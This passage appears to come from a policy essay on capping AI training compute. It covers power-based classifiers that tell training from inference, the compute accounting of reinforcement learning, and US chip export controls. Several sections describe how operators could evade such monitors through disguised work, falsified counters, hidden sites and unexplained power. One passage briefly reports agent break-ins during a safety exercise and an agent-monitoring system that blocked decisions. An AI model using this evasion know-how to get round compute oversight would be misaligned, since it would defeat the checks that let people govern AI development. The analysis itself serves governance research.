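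Giving scientists more money would help them less under a cap than it does now. If the number of chips can't increase, a bigger grant for one laboratory mostly lets it outbid another laboratory or a small company, since the large developers can match any price a university could offer. The government would have to reserve chips for scientists instead. For example, it could require large cloud providers to set aside a share of their capacity, or it could exempt public research computers from a construction halt, which the moratorium bill doesn't do.

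A government could protect university research while weakening a limit on total capacity only slightly. One percent of 16 million H100-equivalents is 160,000, or nearly 30 machines the size of Isambard-AI. If all of it came from the five frontier developers, they would lose less than 3 percent of their compute.

It would have to divide the reserve, though, because 160,000 H100s in a single cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. If no project could use more than 1,000 chips for a month, the largest possible run would be about 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit. That would be enough for most academic projects, though perhaps not for the largest models in biology or climate science. Some safety research also needs more.

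A reserve of chips would also not cover the growing number of scientists who use commercial models. A quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In biology, 17 percent acknowledged using language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These researchers depend on the inference capacity of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. If a shortage made those services more expensive or scarcer, a public supercomputer would be only a partial substitute, because it can't run models whose developers keep the weights private.

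To protect this work, a government could make developers offer researchers a certain amount of inference at a fixed price. It would then have to decide who counts as a researcher and what counts as science. If a university trains a general-purpose model to suggest new drug molecules, the project is scientific, but a large enough model would also be the kind that MIRI wants to ban.

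## Whether an overseer can tell training from inference

A cap on large training runs would spare chatbots and much of science only if an overseer could tell which chips are training. *Workload classification* means inferring what a chip is doing from outside signals, such as its power draw, without reading the code or data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that MIRI's draft treaty depends on it.

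In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work by signals such as power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide that work. Experiments in 2026 showed that classification is fairly easy for ordinary work on a few chips. False alarms, tampering and scale are harder problems.

### Why training looks different

Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing the text, and so about three times as much energy, because training adds a backward pass. No operator can train the model without this extra computation.

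After the backward pass, a part of the training program called the optimizer changes the model's parameters. This step mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle and its power draw briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this update is the clearest sign of training.

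Inference draws power in a different pattern from training. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, at 80 to 90 percent of its rated power. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at 40 to 60 percent, because it spends much of that time waiting for memory, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that power drops to the idle level when a training program saves a copy of the model, whereas a busy chatbot server's power never drops that far.

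Training and inference also differ in how they use memory and the network. Training must store intermediate results for the backward pass, while inference mainly needs the parameters and a record of the conversation so far. The chips in a training cluster also combine their results after every step, so thousands of them work and pause together about once a second. Chatbot requests arrive at irregular times and don't produce this regular pattern.

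A single reading of a chip's activity isn't enough to tell training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 kinds of inference on an H100. In 35 percent of them, the amount of arithmetic the chip did for each byte it moved to or from memory was in the same range as for training. Prompt processing was one of the closest matches. Classifiers therefore have to look at how the signals change over time.

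### What the experiments found

Nvidia's chips already have counters that report their condition. Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters, including those for power, temperature, memory use and the data going in and out. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to data center chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used part of the data to fit a classifier and the rest to test it.

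The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else as training. It also worked on chip models it had not learned from, as long as it had learned from a variety of others. Rahman works at MIRI, which has an interest in the answer, but the two authors invite others to try to defeat the classifier.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip instead, with a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. (Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.) But all their inference traces were of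 prompt processing, so they didn't test the classifier on a chip that was generating answers.

In both studies, accuracy fell in some cases when the operator disguised the work.

Classifiers can also mislabel harmless work as training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled 2.4 percent of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other, which they had strengthened against disguised work, labeled all of it as training. Kimpson's equipment recorded the signal somewhat differently from theirs, which may explain part of the error. Even so, an inspector could not have told beforehand from the second classifier that it would fail this way.

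### One flag in four

When violations are rare, even these low error rates make most flags wrong, as in the earlier example of the inspector's test. Suppose that 1 in 100 monitored jobs is undeclared training and that an overseer checks each job once, with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. Out of 10,000 jobs:

- 100 are undeclared training, and the classifier flags 99 of them
- 9,900 are something else, and the classifier flags 303 of them

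About one in four flags is correct (99 of 402). In the experiment, 97 percent of flags were correct, but this was because more than half of the runs were training.

The error rates also apply to 30-second periods of activity, not to whole jobs. A chip that ran only permitted inference all day would produce about 88 false flags over 2,880 such periods. A site with 100,000 of these chips would produce nearly nine million a day. No inspector could act on single flags, so the overseer has to combine them.

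If the errors were independent, this would be easy. The table gives the share of flagged jobs that really are undeclared training if the overseer flags a job only when every check points to training:

| Share of jobs that are undeclared training | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 51% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 77% |

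But the errors aren't independent. If most false flags come from one kind of inference, repeated checks will keep mistaking it for training. The benefit of repeated checks is therefore smaller than in the table, and it depends on how varied the errors are.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) accounted for this problem. They simulated a whole data center's power-meter readings and looked for the once-a-second fluctuation that a large training run produces. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. To judge a whole day, they added up the evidence from successive five-minute periods and required much stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

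At that rate, if 1 in 100 sites were secretly training and the method caught them all, nearly nine in ten alarms would be correct. That would be good enough to decide where to send inspectors. But none of the data came from a real data center, and the researchers had to create their own model of inference because no published one suited their purpose.

They also list harmless things that could produce a similar rhythm: large overnight batches of inference, servers that only process prompts, and even a chip's own power controller. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each site, as physicists who search for gravitational waves do for their instruments.

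False alarms do less damage if an alarm only starts an inquiry. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. Suppose an inspector reviews the records of all 402 flagged jobs in the earlier example, and clears 95 percent of the 303 that broke no rules and none of the 99 that did. The inspector would then make 99 correct accusations and about 15 false ones, after reviewing 402 jobs instead of 10,000. Cutting off every flagged job at once would stop all 303 legitimate ones.

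The overseer can also choose how readily the classifier flags a workload as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson's own method checks whether a chip is doing what its operator said it would do. Inspectors first record the chip's current during each kind of permitted work, and later flag any readings that look different. They don't need examples of forbidden training to set this up.

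In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip, this method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with that false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive over 11,000 false alarms an hour. But a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms.

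The method needs recordings of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it. With recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged an average of 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made and test the monitor with real training from time to time, because a monitor that raises no alarms may not be working. The experiment used one tiny model, with 168 million parameters. A company that serves dozens of large models to millions of users would have far more to record.

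Even a perfect answer about the kind of work wouldn't tell inspectors how much of it a chip had done, which they need to know to enforce a FLOP threshold. Power is a poor guide to this, because the energy that an operation takes depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's clock speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to reveal on Nvidia's A100 chips. They showed that it could be at least 41 percent of the chip's capacity, and calculated that it could be no more than 116 percent. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster in some number formats than in others.)

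Inspectors could lower the upper figure to 5.9 percent by rerunning the declared work on their own chips, but only under several further assumptions. One is that they know the chip's clock speed, and no method for measuring it is ready for use. Nobody has shown that 5.9 percent would also apply to a site like New Carlisle, but if it did, the unexplained part of a year's capacity would still be enough for at least five runs of 10^26 FLOP.

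### What science looks like to a classifier

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The later experiments have begun to provide these rates, and suggest that detailed measurements can separate AI from much other computing. Rahman and Tajdari included 65 runs of scientific work, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads were mostly short test programs for tasks such as sorting and multiplying matrices.

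Neither study included a climate model that runs on thousands of chips for weeks. Many simulations advance in regular time steps and exchange data after each one, so their power use might look much like that of training.

Science that uses AI is harder to protect, because a classifier that correctly detects training can still flag harmless research. If a biologist trains a model on protein sequences, the classifier can correctly label the work as training, but the chip's power draw doesn't reveal whether the model is learning about proteins or computer hacking. An accuracy figure of 98 percent counts that flag as correct. Someone has to look at the code or data to clear the project, or the biologist has to declare it in advance.

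Declarations would suit a chatbot company better than a university, because the company's work is much the same every day. In Kimpson's test, undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor's alarm on 99.8 percent of the time. The monitor is meant to do this, but researchers who write a new program every week would have to declare each one or put up with constant alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Scientists could move non-AI work to ordinary processors, inspectors could read the code, or engineers could develop a separate check for each important type of work. For research that isn't secret, inspectors could also skip the elaborate measures that protect confidential data. A university climate group could probably agree to that, but a drug company might not.

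### Counters, probes and who controls them

Readings from chip counters are reliable only if whoever controls the machine is trustworthy. A cloud customer controls its own programs but not the provider's equipment, so a provider could use Rahman and Tajdari's method on its customers without much new hardware. This would fill the gap billing records leave in the customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed.

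The owner of a data center could falsify the counters' readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold against such an owner only with three protections: a way to read the counters that the owner can't alter, a secure signature on the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Kimpson and colleagues note that the protected readings and verified monitoring software don't yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

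O'Gara and colleagues want such protections to withstand skilled, well-funded attackers, possibly including governments. Ansari thinks that is too much to ask and that it would be enough for tampering to leave visible traces, as in nuclear inspections. His standard is more realistic, but it works only if inspectors can visit regularly and evidence of tampering has consequences.

Inspectors who use their own probes avoid false counter readings, but they need access to the hardware and have to guard the probes. At one per chip, a large site would need 100,000 probes. A meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper. According to simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, it would have to take at least two readings a second, a modest rate. But it would measure only the building's total power use.

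Other researchers have looked for signals that don't depend on the owner's honesty. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements of how long a chip takes to do certain tasks and how it uses memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data going in and out of a cluster, so inspectors can later compare the record with what the owner declared. Using several of these methods together would make false reports harder, since a report would have to match the results of each one.

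No published experiment covers a whole data center. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and the two studies with probes used a single chip, whereas a frontier training run may use over 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain easy to recognize because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, but they didn't test chips answering many users at once, which is most of what a chatbot company's chips do, so the false-alarm rate in a real data center could be quite different. All the chips tested were Nvidia's. Google and Amazon own millions of chips of their own design, and nobody has yet shown that the same signals work on them.

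None of these methods detects an undeclared site. A classifier needs a counter to read or a cable to measure, so inspectors have to find the building first. Better classification might give a cheater more reason to use hidden chips.

### What monitoring gives away

Rahman and Tajdari's counters don't show a model's parameters, its training data or what users ask it. Reading them is therefore much less intrusive than reading code or logging requests, and companies should find it easier to accept.

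Detailed power measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design and parameters of AI models. Other researchers have reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which parts of a model switched on. A probe that can recognize training could therefore also help someone steal a model, which is a serious objection if the inspectors come from a rival country.

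One remedy is a less sensitive probe. Gargiulo and Kulp took about ten million readings a second, but accuracy fell only two points, to 95 percent, when they kept about 38,000 a second. An agreement could require the slower rate, which would presumably reveal less. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the devices only on site, with the owner watching, and that the owner be allowed to open a random sample to check for hidden functions.

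Some secrets would be hard to protect however often the meter takes a reading. Anyone reading a meter that can detect a large training run would also learn when a company starts one and how long it lasts, which competitors and investors would like to know. To check a company's work against its declaration, inspectors need a list of everything the company runs, and to rerun that work they also need the code and data. If they reran it on a cluster that both sides trust, only the result of the check would get out, but nobody has built one for this purpose.

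Governments could also misuse the system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that chip monitoring could be used for surveillance and to suppress legitimate work. The danger is greater if the monitoring device can also switch the chips off. For such devices, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make abuse harder, but would also give a government that was breaking the rules more time to finish its training run.

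## Whether the line between training and inference separates danger from benefit

If the classifiers worked perfectly on every chip at every site, an overseer would know which chips were training models and which were running them. That would separate dangerous AI from beneficial AI only if the danger came from training and the benefit from inference.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) distinguishes two ways to use extra inference. A company can let a finished model work longer on a user's task, which he calls inference at deployment. It can also have a model work at length during development and train on the results, which he calls inference during training. Of these two, compute thresholds count only inference during training.

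### Inference that thresholds miss, and inference they count

Inference at deployment adds nothing to a model's training FLOP. Yet Ord estimates that ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times as much *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb: each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponents add up like this:

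- 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

If the model could make good use of so much inference, it would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU and California thresholds. Ord notes that performance often stops improving after inference has grown a few hundredfold or thousandfold, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model.

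A regulator could count deployment inference toward the threshold, but then a model might be over the threshold for one user and under it for another. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models that have learned to reason at length. Most leading models now reason this way, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

If a model uses 100 times as much computation for inference on each task, the same chips can do only 1 percent as many tasks. Ord thinks this makes a stolen or openly published model less valuable to someone who wants to run it on a large scale. But the extra computation could make the model more dangerous in the hands of someone who needs good answers to only a few questions, such as how to make a chemical weapon.

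Ord reads the EU's threshold as including inference during training. But he says the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the EU market, so a company could use a much better model internally without outsiders knowing. *Beyond Training*, however, cites research that finds the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, though how the Act would apply to inference is still unclear.

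Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as an example of what inference during training can achieve. Two copies of a model played 25,000 games against each other, each searching many possible continuations before every move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had found. The improved model made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

Within 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, still professional level. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a company succeed in applying AlphaGo Zero's method to language models, and he warns that it might soon stop working for them. But a program like AlphaGo Zero has no separate training phase to ban, because nearly all its training data comes from inference.

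### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also mixes training and inference, because the model learns from attempts it generates through inference. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the model changes with every update, so it has to keep generating new attempts instead of reusing old ones.

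In one popular method, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The training program gives each attempt a weight, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the attempts, although generating them took just as much computation.

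By the earlier rule of thumb, generating an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on it takes another 6, so *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 8 in all. Some methods also compare the model with an older copy of itself, which brings the total to 10, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Scoring takes almost no compute if a simple rule can check the answer, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that it can take a lot if another model does the grading.

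So generation makes up a quarter of the 8 FLOP. It takes a much larger share of the time, because a chip that writes one token at a time mostly waits for its memory. Assume that generation runs at 5 percent of an H100's top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and updating at 35 percent. Both are assumptions: 5 percent is the low end of the range that Denain and Wu use for RL as a whole, and 35 percent is the high end of their range for pretraining. If the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example makes eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the times on one chip are:

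- generation: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 80,000 = 8 × 10^16 FLOP, or 1,600 seconds
- update: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 80,000 = 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 690 seconds

Generation takes 70 percent of the total.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that 5 percent is reasonable and 35 percent is too high. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives 21 percent for pretraining. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured 3 to 10 percent for small models that generate text and audio on an H100. The share of chip time that goes to generation depends on both numbers:

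| Speed when generating | Speed when updating | Share of time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (assumed) | 35% (assumed) | 70% |
| 3.3% (measured) | 21% (measured in pretraining) | 68% |
| 10% (measured) | 21% (measured in pretraining) | 41% |
| Same as updating | Same as generating | 25% |

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, found a similar contrast using a built-in counter that shows how busy the chip is. For the main matrix calculations, the counter averaged 92 percent while the model read a prompt and 9.4 percent while it wrote its response. They warn, however, that the counter greatly overstates how much useful arithmetic the chip does.

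Others have timed RL directly. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of each step. In their own tests, which had shorter answers, it took 49 to 58 percent. In *Libra* (2026), lengthening sequences from 1,000 tokens to 32,000 increased generation time from 30 seconds to 2,850 and training time from 135 seconds to 527, which raised generation's share of the two from 18 to 84 percent.

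Agents that use tools take even longer. In an experiment with coding agents, *PEARL* (2026) found that generation took 82 percent of the time even with four times as many chips as training. Part of this time is wasted. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that each step lost 17 to 40 percent of its chip time to idle and half-used chips, mostly because the whole system had to wait for the slowest attempts.

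The large model Beam, for example, was pretrained on 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. Its main RL run used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, which is more than twice as much chip time. During that run, 3.9 to 5.4 chips generated attempts for each chip doing updates, so 80 to 84 percent of the chips were doing inference.

Pretraining took just under 4 × 10^24 FLOP, judging by the number of chips, their speed and the time lost to interruptions. If the RL updates ran at about 8 percent of top speed, as Beam's training on very long texts did, the RL run took about 10^24 FLOP. RL would then account for less than a quarter of the total FLOP, despite taking over two-thirds of the chip time.

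Beam would look like mostly pretraining to an overseer who counted FLOP, but mostly inference to one who classified chips by their use. A ban on training would still stop an RL run, because the run can't continue without updating the model. But most of the run's chips could be in a building that inspectors had approved for inference only. The inspectors would have to find out where the output went to tell whether those chips were serving customers or helping to train a new model.

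### Dangerous inference

Inference can also be dangerous when no training follows. For example, finished models do AI research, and Claude led 26 percent of that research at Anthropic in August 2026.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic reached this number. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work. A separate Claude model then rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means AI did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised.

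By this measure, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, and it would be better if someone else had. But a generous rater would probably have inflated the February figure too, so the increase is more convincing than the August figure itself.

Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doing a quarter of the work therefore hasn't made research several times faster. People still make many of the important decisions, though Claude is getting better at those too. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent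 in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

An AI researcher of this kind doesn't need many chips. One H100 running at 5 percent of its top speed can support one agent that uses the 500-billion-parameter model and writes 50 tokens a second. Ten thousand such agents would need about 10,000 chips, or 1.4 percent of the computing power at New Carlisle. They would look to an overseer like customers of a coding service.

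The agents' experiments are easier to limit because many of them involve training. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents can build AI systems themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept all four of its chips busy most of the time when it worked on pretraining, but barely used its one chip when it worked on a *harness*, or scaffolding. A cap on training could therefore slow some of the research that AI does, but not its work on harnesses.

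Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself and only computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If that happens, a limit on total computing power would restrict both the AI systems doing the research and the experiments they run. A limit on training alone would restrict only the experiments, which is an argument for the blunter limit on total computing power.

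The other danger is what agents do while they run, as in the break-ins that several companies disclosed in 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a safety exercise at the time. Running a model through an exercise is inference, so a perfect classifier would have labeled it as such and raised no alarm.

Similar accidents could happen during training, because a model learning to be an agent has to practice on real computers. Beam's main RL run produced over 100 million attempts, and those that used tools ran in *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to contain whatever the agent does. Preventing these accidents depends on whether the sandboxes work, not on the size of the training run.

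IT之家 reports that in August Anthropic's monitoring system checked over a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or more than 20,000. Not all of the blocked decisions would have done harm, but no rule about training would have stopped any of them.

### The same inference in mathematics

According to Ord, extra inference helps most when a solution can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. A mathematician can run a model with 1,000 times the usual inference compute on a hard problem and throw away every attempt that fails.

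Even models that anyone can download are now very good at competition mathematics. On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for high school students, Beam scored 97.7 percent and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 99.2 percent.

Using a trained model for mathematics can take far less computation than training it. If the 500-billion-parameter model writes ten million tokens in search of a proof, it uses about 10^19 FLOP, one six-millionth of what its training took. A rule that capped training but allowed inference would not restrict this work, which is an advantage over a limit on total capacity.

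But attackers can also check whether a break-in worked, so an attacker who can try many times without being noticed gains from extra inference just as the mathematician does. A limit on how long a model may reason would therefore hinder both. Telling a proof from an attack requires looking at the request or the output, which platforms can inspect but power meters don't record.

### Small models for biology

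Some models could be hazardous even though training them took much less computation than training a chatbot. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on DNA instead of text and can generate new genetic sequences. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code (tokens), so its training took 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP.

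Evo 2 is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which applies only to general-purpose models anyway. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general one. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a separate threshold for such models.

At the training speed assumed in earlier examples, 100 H100s can reach 10^23 FLOP in about 29 days. A university could do this, so a ban on training runs of this size would affect a good deal of ordinary biology. The same model may help one person design a virus that delivers gene therapy and another design a more harmful virus. It is uncertain how much the second person would gain, because turning a sequence on a computer into a weapon takes laboratory skill.

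Lowering the threshold can't separate these two uses, but choosing the training data might. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. Excluding those genomes is much more selective than any limit on FLOP.

Leaving genomes out of the training data is also easier to undo, because the developers published the weights. Someone with the missing genomes could train the model further on them. If that took 1 percent of the original compute, 16 H100s could do it in about five weeks. Running the model is easier still, since its parameters occupy about 80 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision and fit on one or two large chips.

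### Whether a cap on training also limits inference

People who want to cap training can answer much of this well by arguing that inference only brings out abilities the model learned in training. On this view, a model that never learned to break into computers won't start because it has more time to think, so a cap on training also makes later inference safer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that more RL lets models do tasks that no amount of inference at deployment would have let them do before. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also attribute major gains in capability to more RL compute. Beam scored 63.7 percent on a mathematics exam before its RL, and the finished model scored 97.7 percent. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the extra training.

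Ord is more skeptical of training. In *How well does RL scale*, he argues that RL makes poor use of extra compute and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to reason for longer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* makes this argument at more length. He cites Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining without becoming much better. Epoch AI answers that there is little data on RL and that developers have probably learned to do RL more efficiently since the early reasoning models.

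Both could be right, because a model has to learn how to use a long chain of reasoning before extra inference helps much. That supports a cap on training, as long as the cap covers RL and is low enough. MIRI's draft treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a model like Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, could process about 530 billion tokens of RL under that limit. By the rough estimate above, Beam's RL run was ten times as large.

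A cap at the level of today's legal thresholds would do much less, because a model can program well while staying below them. Beam's pretraining and main RL run together took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, yet Beam solved 82 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software.

A cap would also increase the computation needed to use advanced abilities. Forethought's rule of thumb is that a model needs about 720 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 100 times as much compute. New Carlisle could run about 700,000 agents at one per chip, but fewer than 1,000 if each needed 720 times as much computation. This would greatly reduce the danger from huge numbers of agents, but would reduce the danger from a small group less. Epoch AI also expects the cost of reaching any given level of ability to keep falling quickly.

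A cap on new training would not stop the models that led 26 percent of Anthropic's research, because they already exist. The further effect of a cap depends partly on why that share rose so fast after February. A cap would hold back the next increase if the main reason was newer models, but the share could keep rising if the main reason was better scaffolding and more practice at using the models.

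## Whether chip rules can block some uses and permit others

A cap on training requires someone to keep monitoring how chips are used. A rule about which chips companies can buy might avoid this. If a company could buy only chips that worked well for running AI models but were useless for training them, nobody would have to check how it used the chips.

The largest real test of chip rules is the US export controls on China, which took their present form in October 2022. They are meant to keep a rival country and its military behind in AI, so they distinguish between buyers more than between uses. But officials have repeatedly tried to restrict large-scale AI while sparing gaming and other ordinary computing, and the results show how well a chip's specifications predict what people do with it.

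### What the rules measured

The 2022 rules required a license only for chips that reached two limits. The first was on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Games don't need the fast connections that large training runs do, so this limit exempted gaming cards, however fast they could compute.

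Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower connections. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that Chinese companies stockpiled the H800 before the government restricted it in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s.

The 2023 rules dropped the test for connections, so any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. For weaker chips, they added a limit on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit, and the buyer could have rejoined them. Older chips would mostly pass the density limit because they need more silicon for the same speed. Gaming chips were exempt from the density limit but not from the TPP limit, which covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300,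 so Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese gamers.

In December 2024 the U.S. government restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately from chips. It set the limit in bandwidth per square millimeter, so the rule doesn't cover the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. In April 2025 it restricted finished chips based on their memory bandwidth, because of one Nvidia product.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the 2023 rules. Its TPP is 2,368, and a chip with its density would have needed a license from 2,400. It can do only 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, but it has more memory and can read that memory faster:

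| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB per second |

The extra bandwidth matters because a chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory for every token it writes. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that each occupy one byte. The most tokens that one user could get per second are:

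- H100: 3,400 ÷ 70 ≈ 49
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

In an idealized calculation, the H20 is 18 percent faster than the H100, close to the 20 percent advantage that Somala reports for small groups of users. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. By the same calculation, the H100 becomes faster at about 40 users. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts.

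The 2023 rules did roughly what a supporter of capping training might want, cutting a chip's training speed by 85 percent while leaving it very good at writing answers. But they didn't stop training. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the files that Tencent published with Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model of the time. Tencent says in its description of the model that it used H20s for training.

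A limit on each chip's speed does little to restrict training without a limit on how many chips a buyer can have. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 H20s could do this in about six weeks, and 10,000 H100s in about six days. Tencent could make up the difference by waiting or by buying more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, which together could do as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s.

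Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has made controls based on hardware thresholds futile. Their evidence shows only that the controls didn't prevent training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months before Hunyuan-Large, took about 17 times as much computation to train, which would have been much harder to do on H20s.

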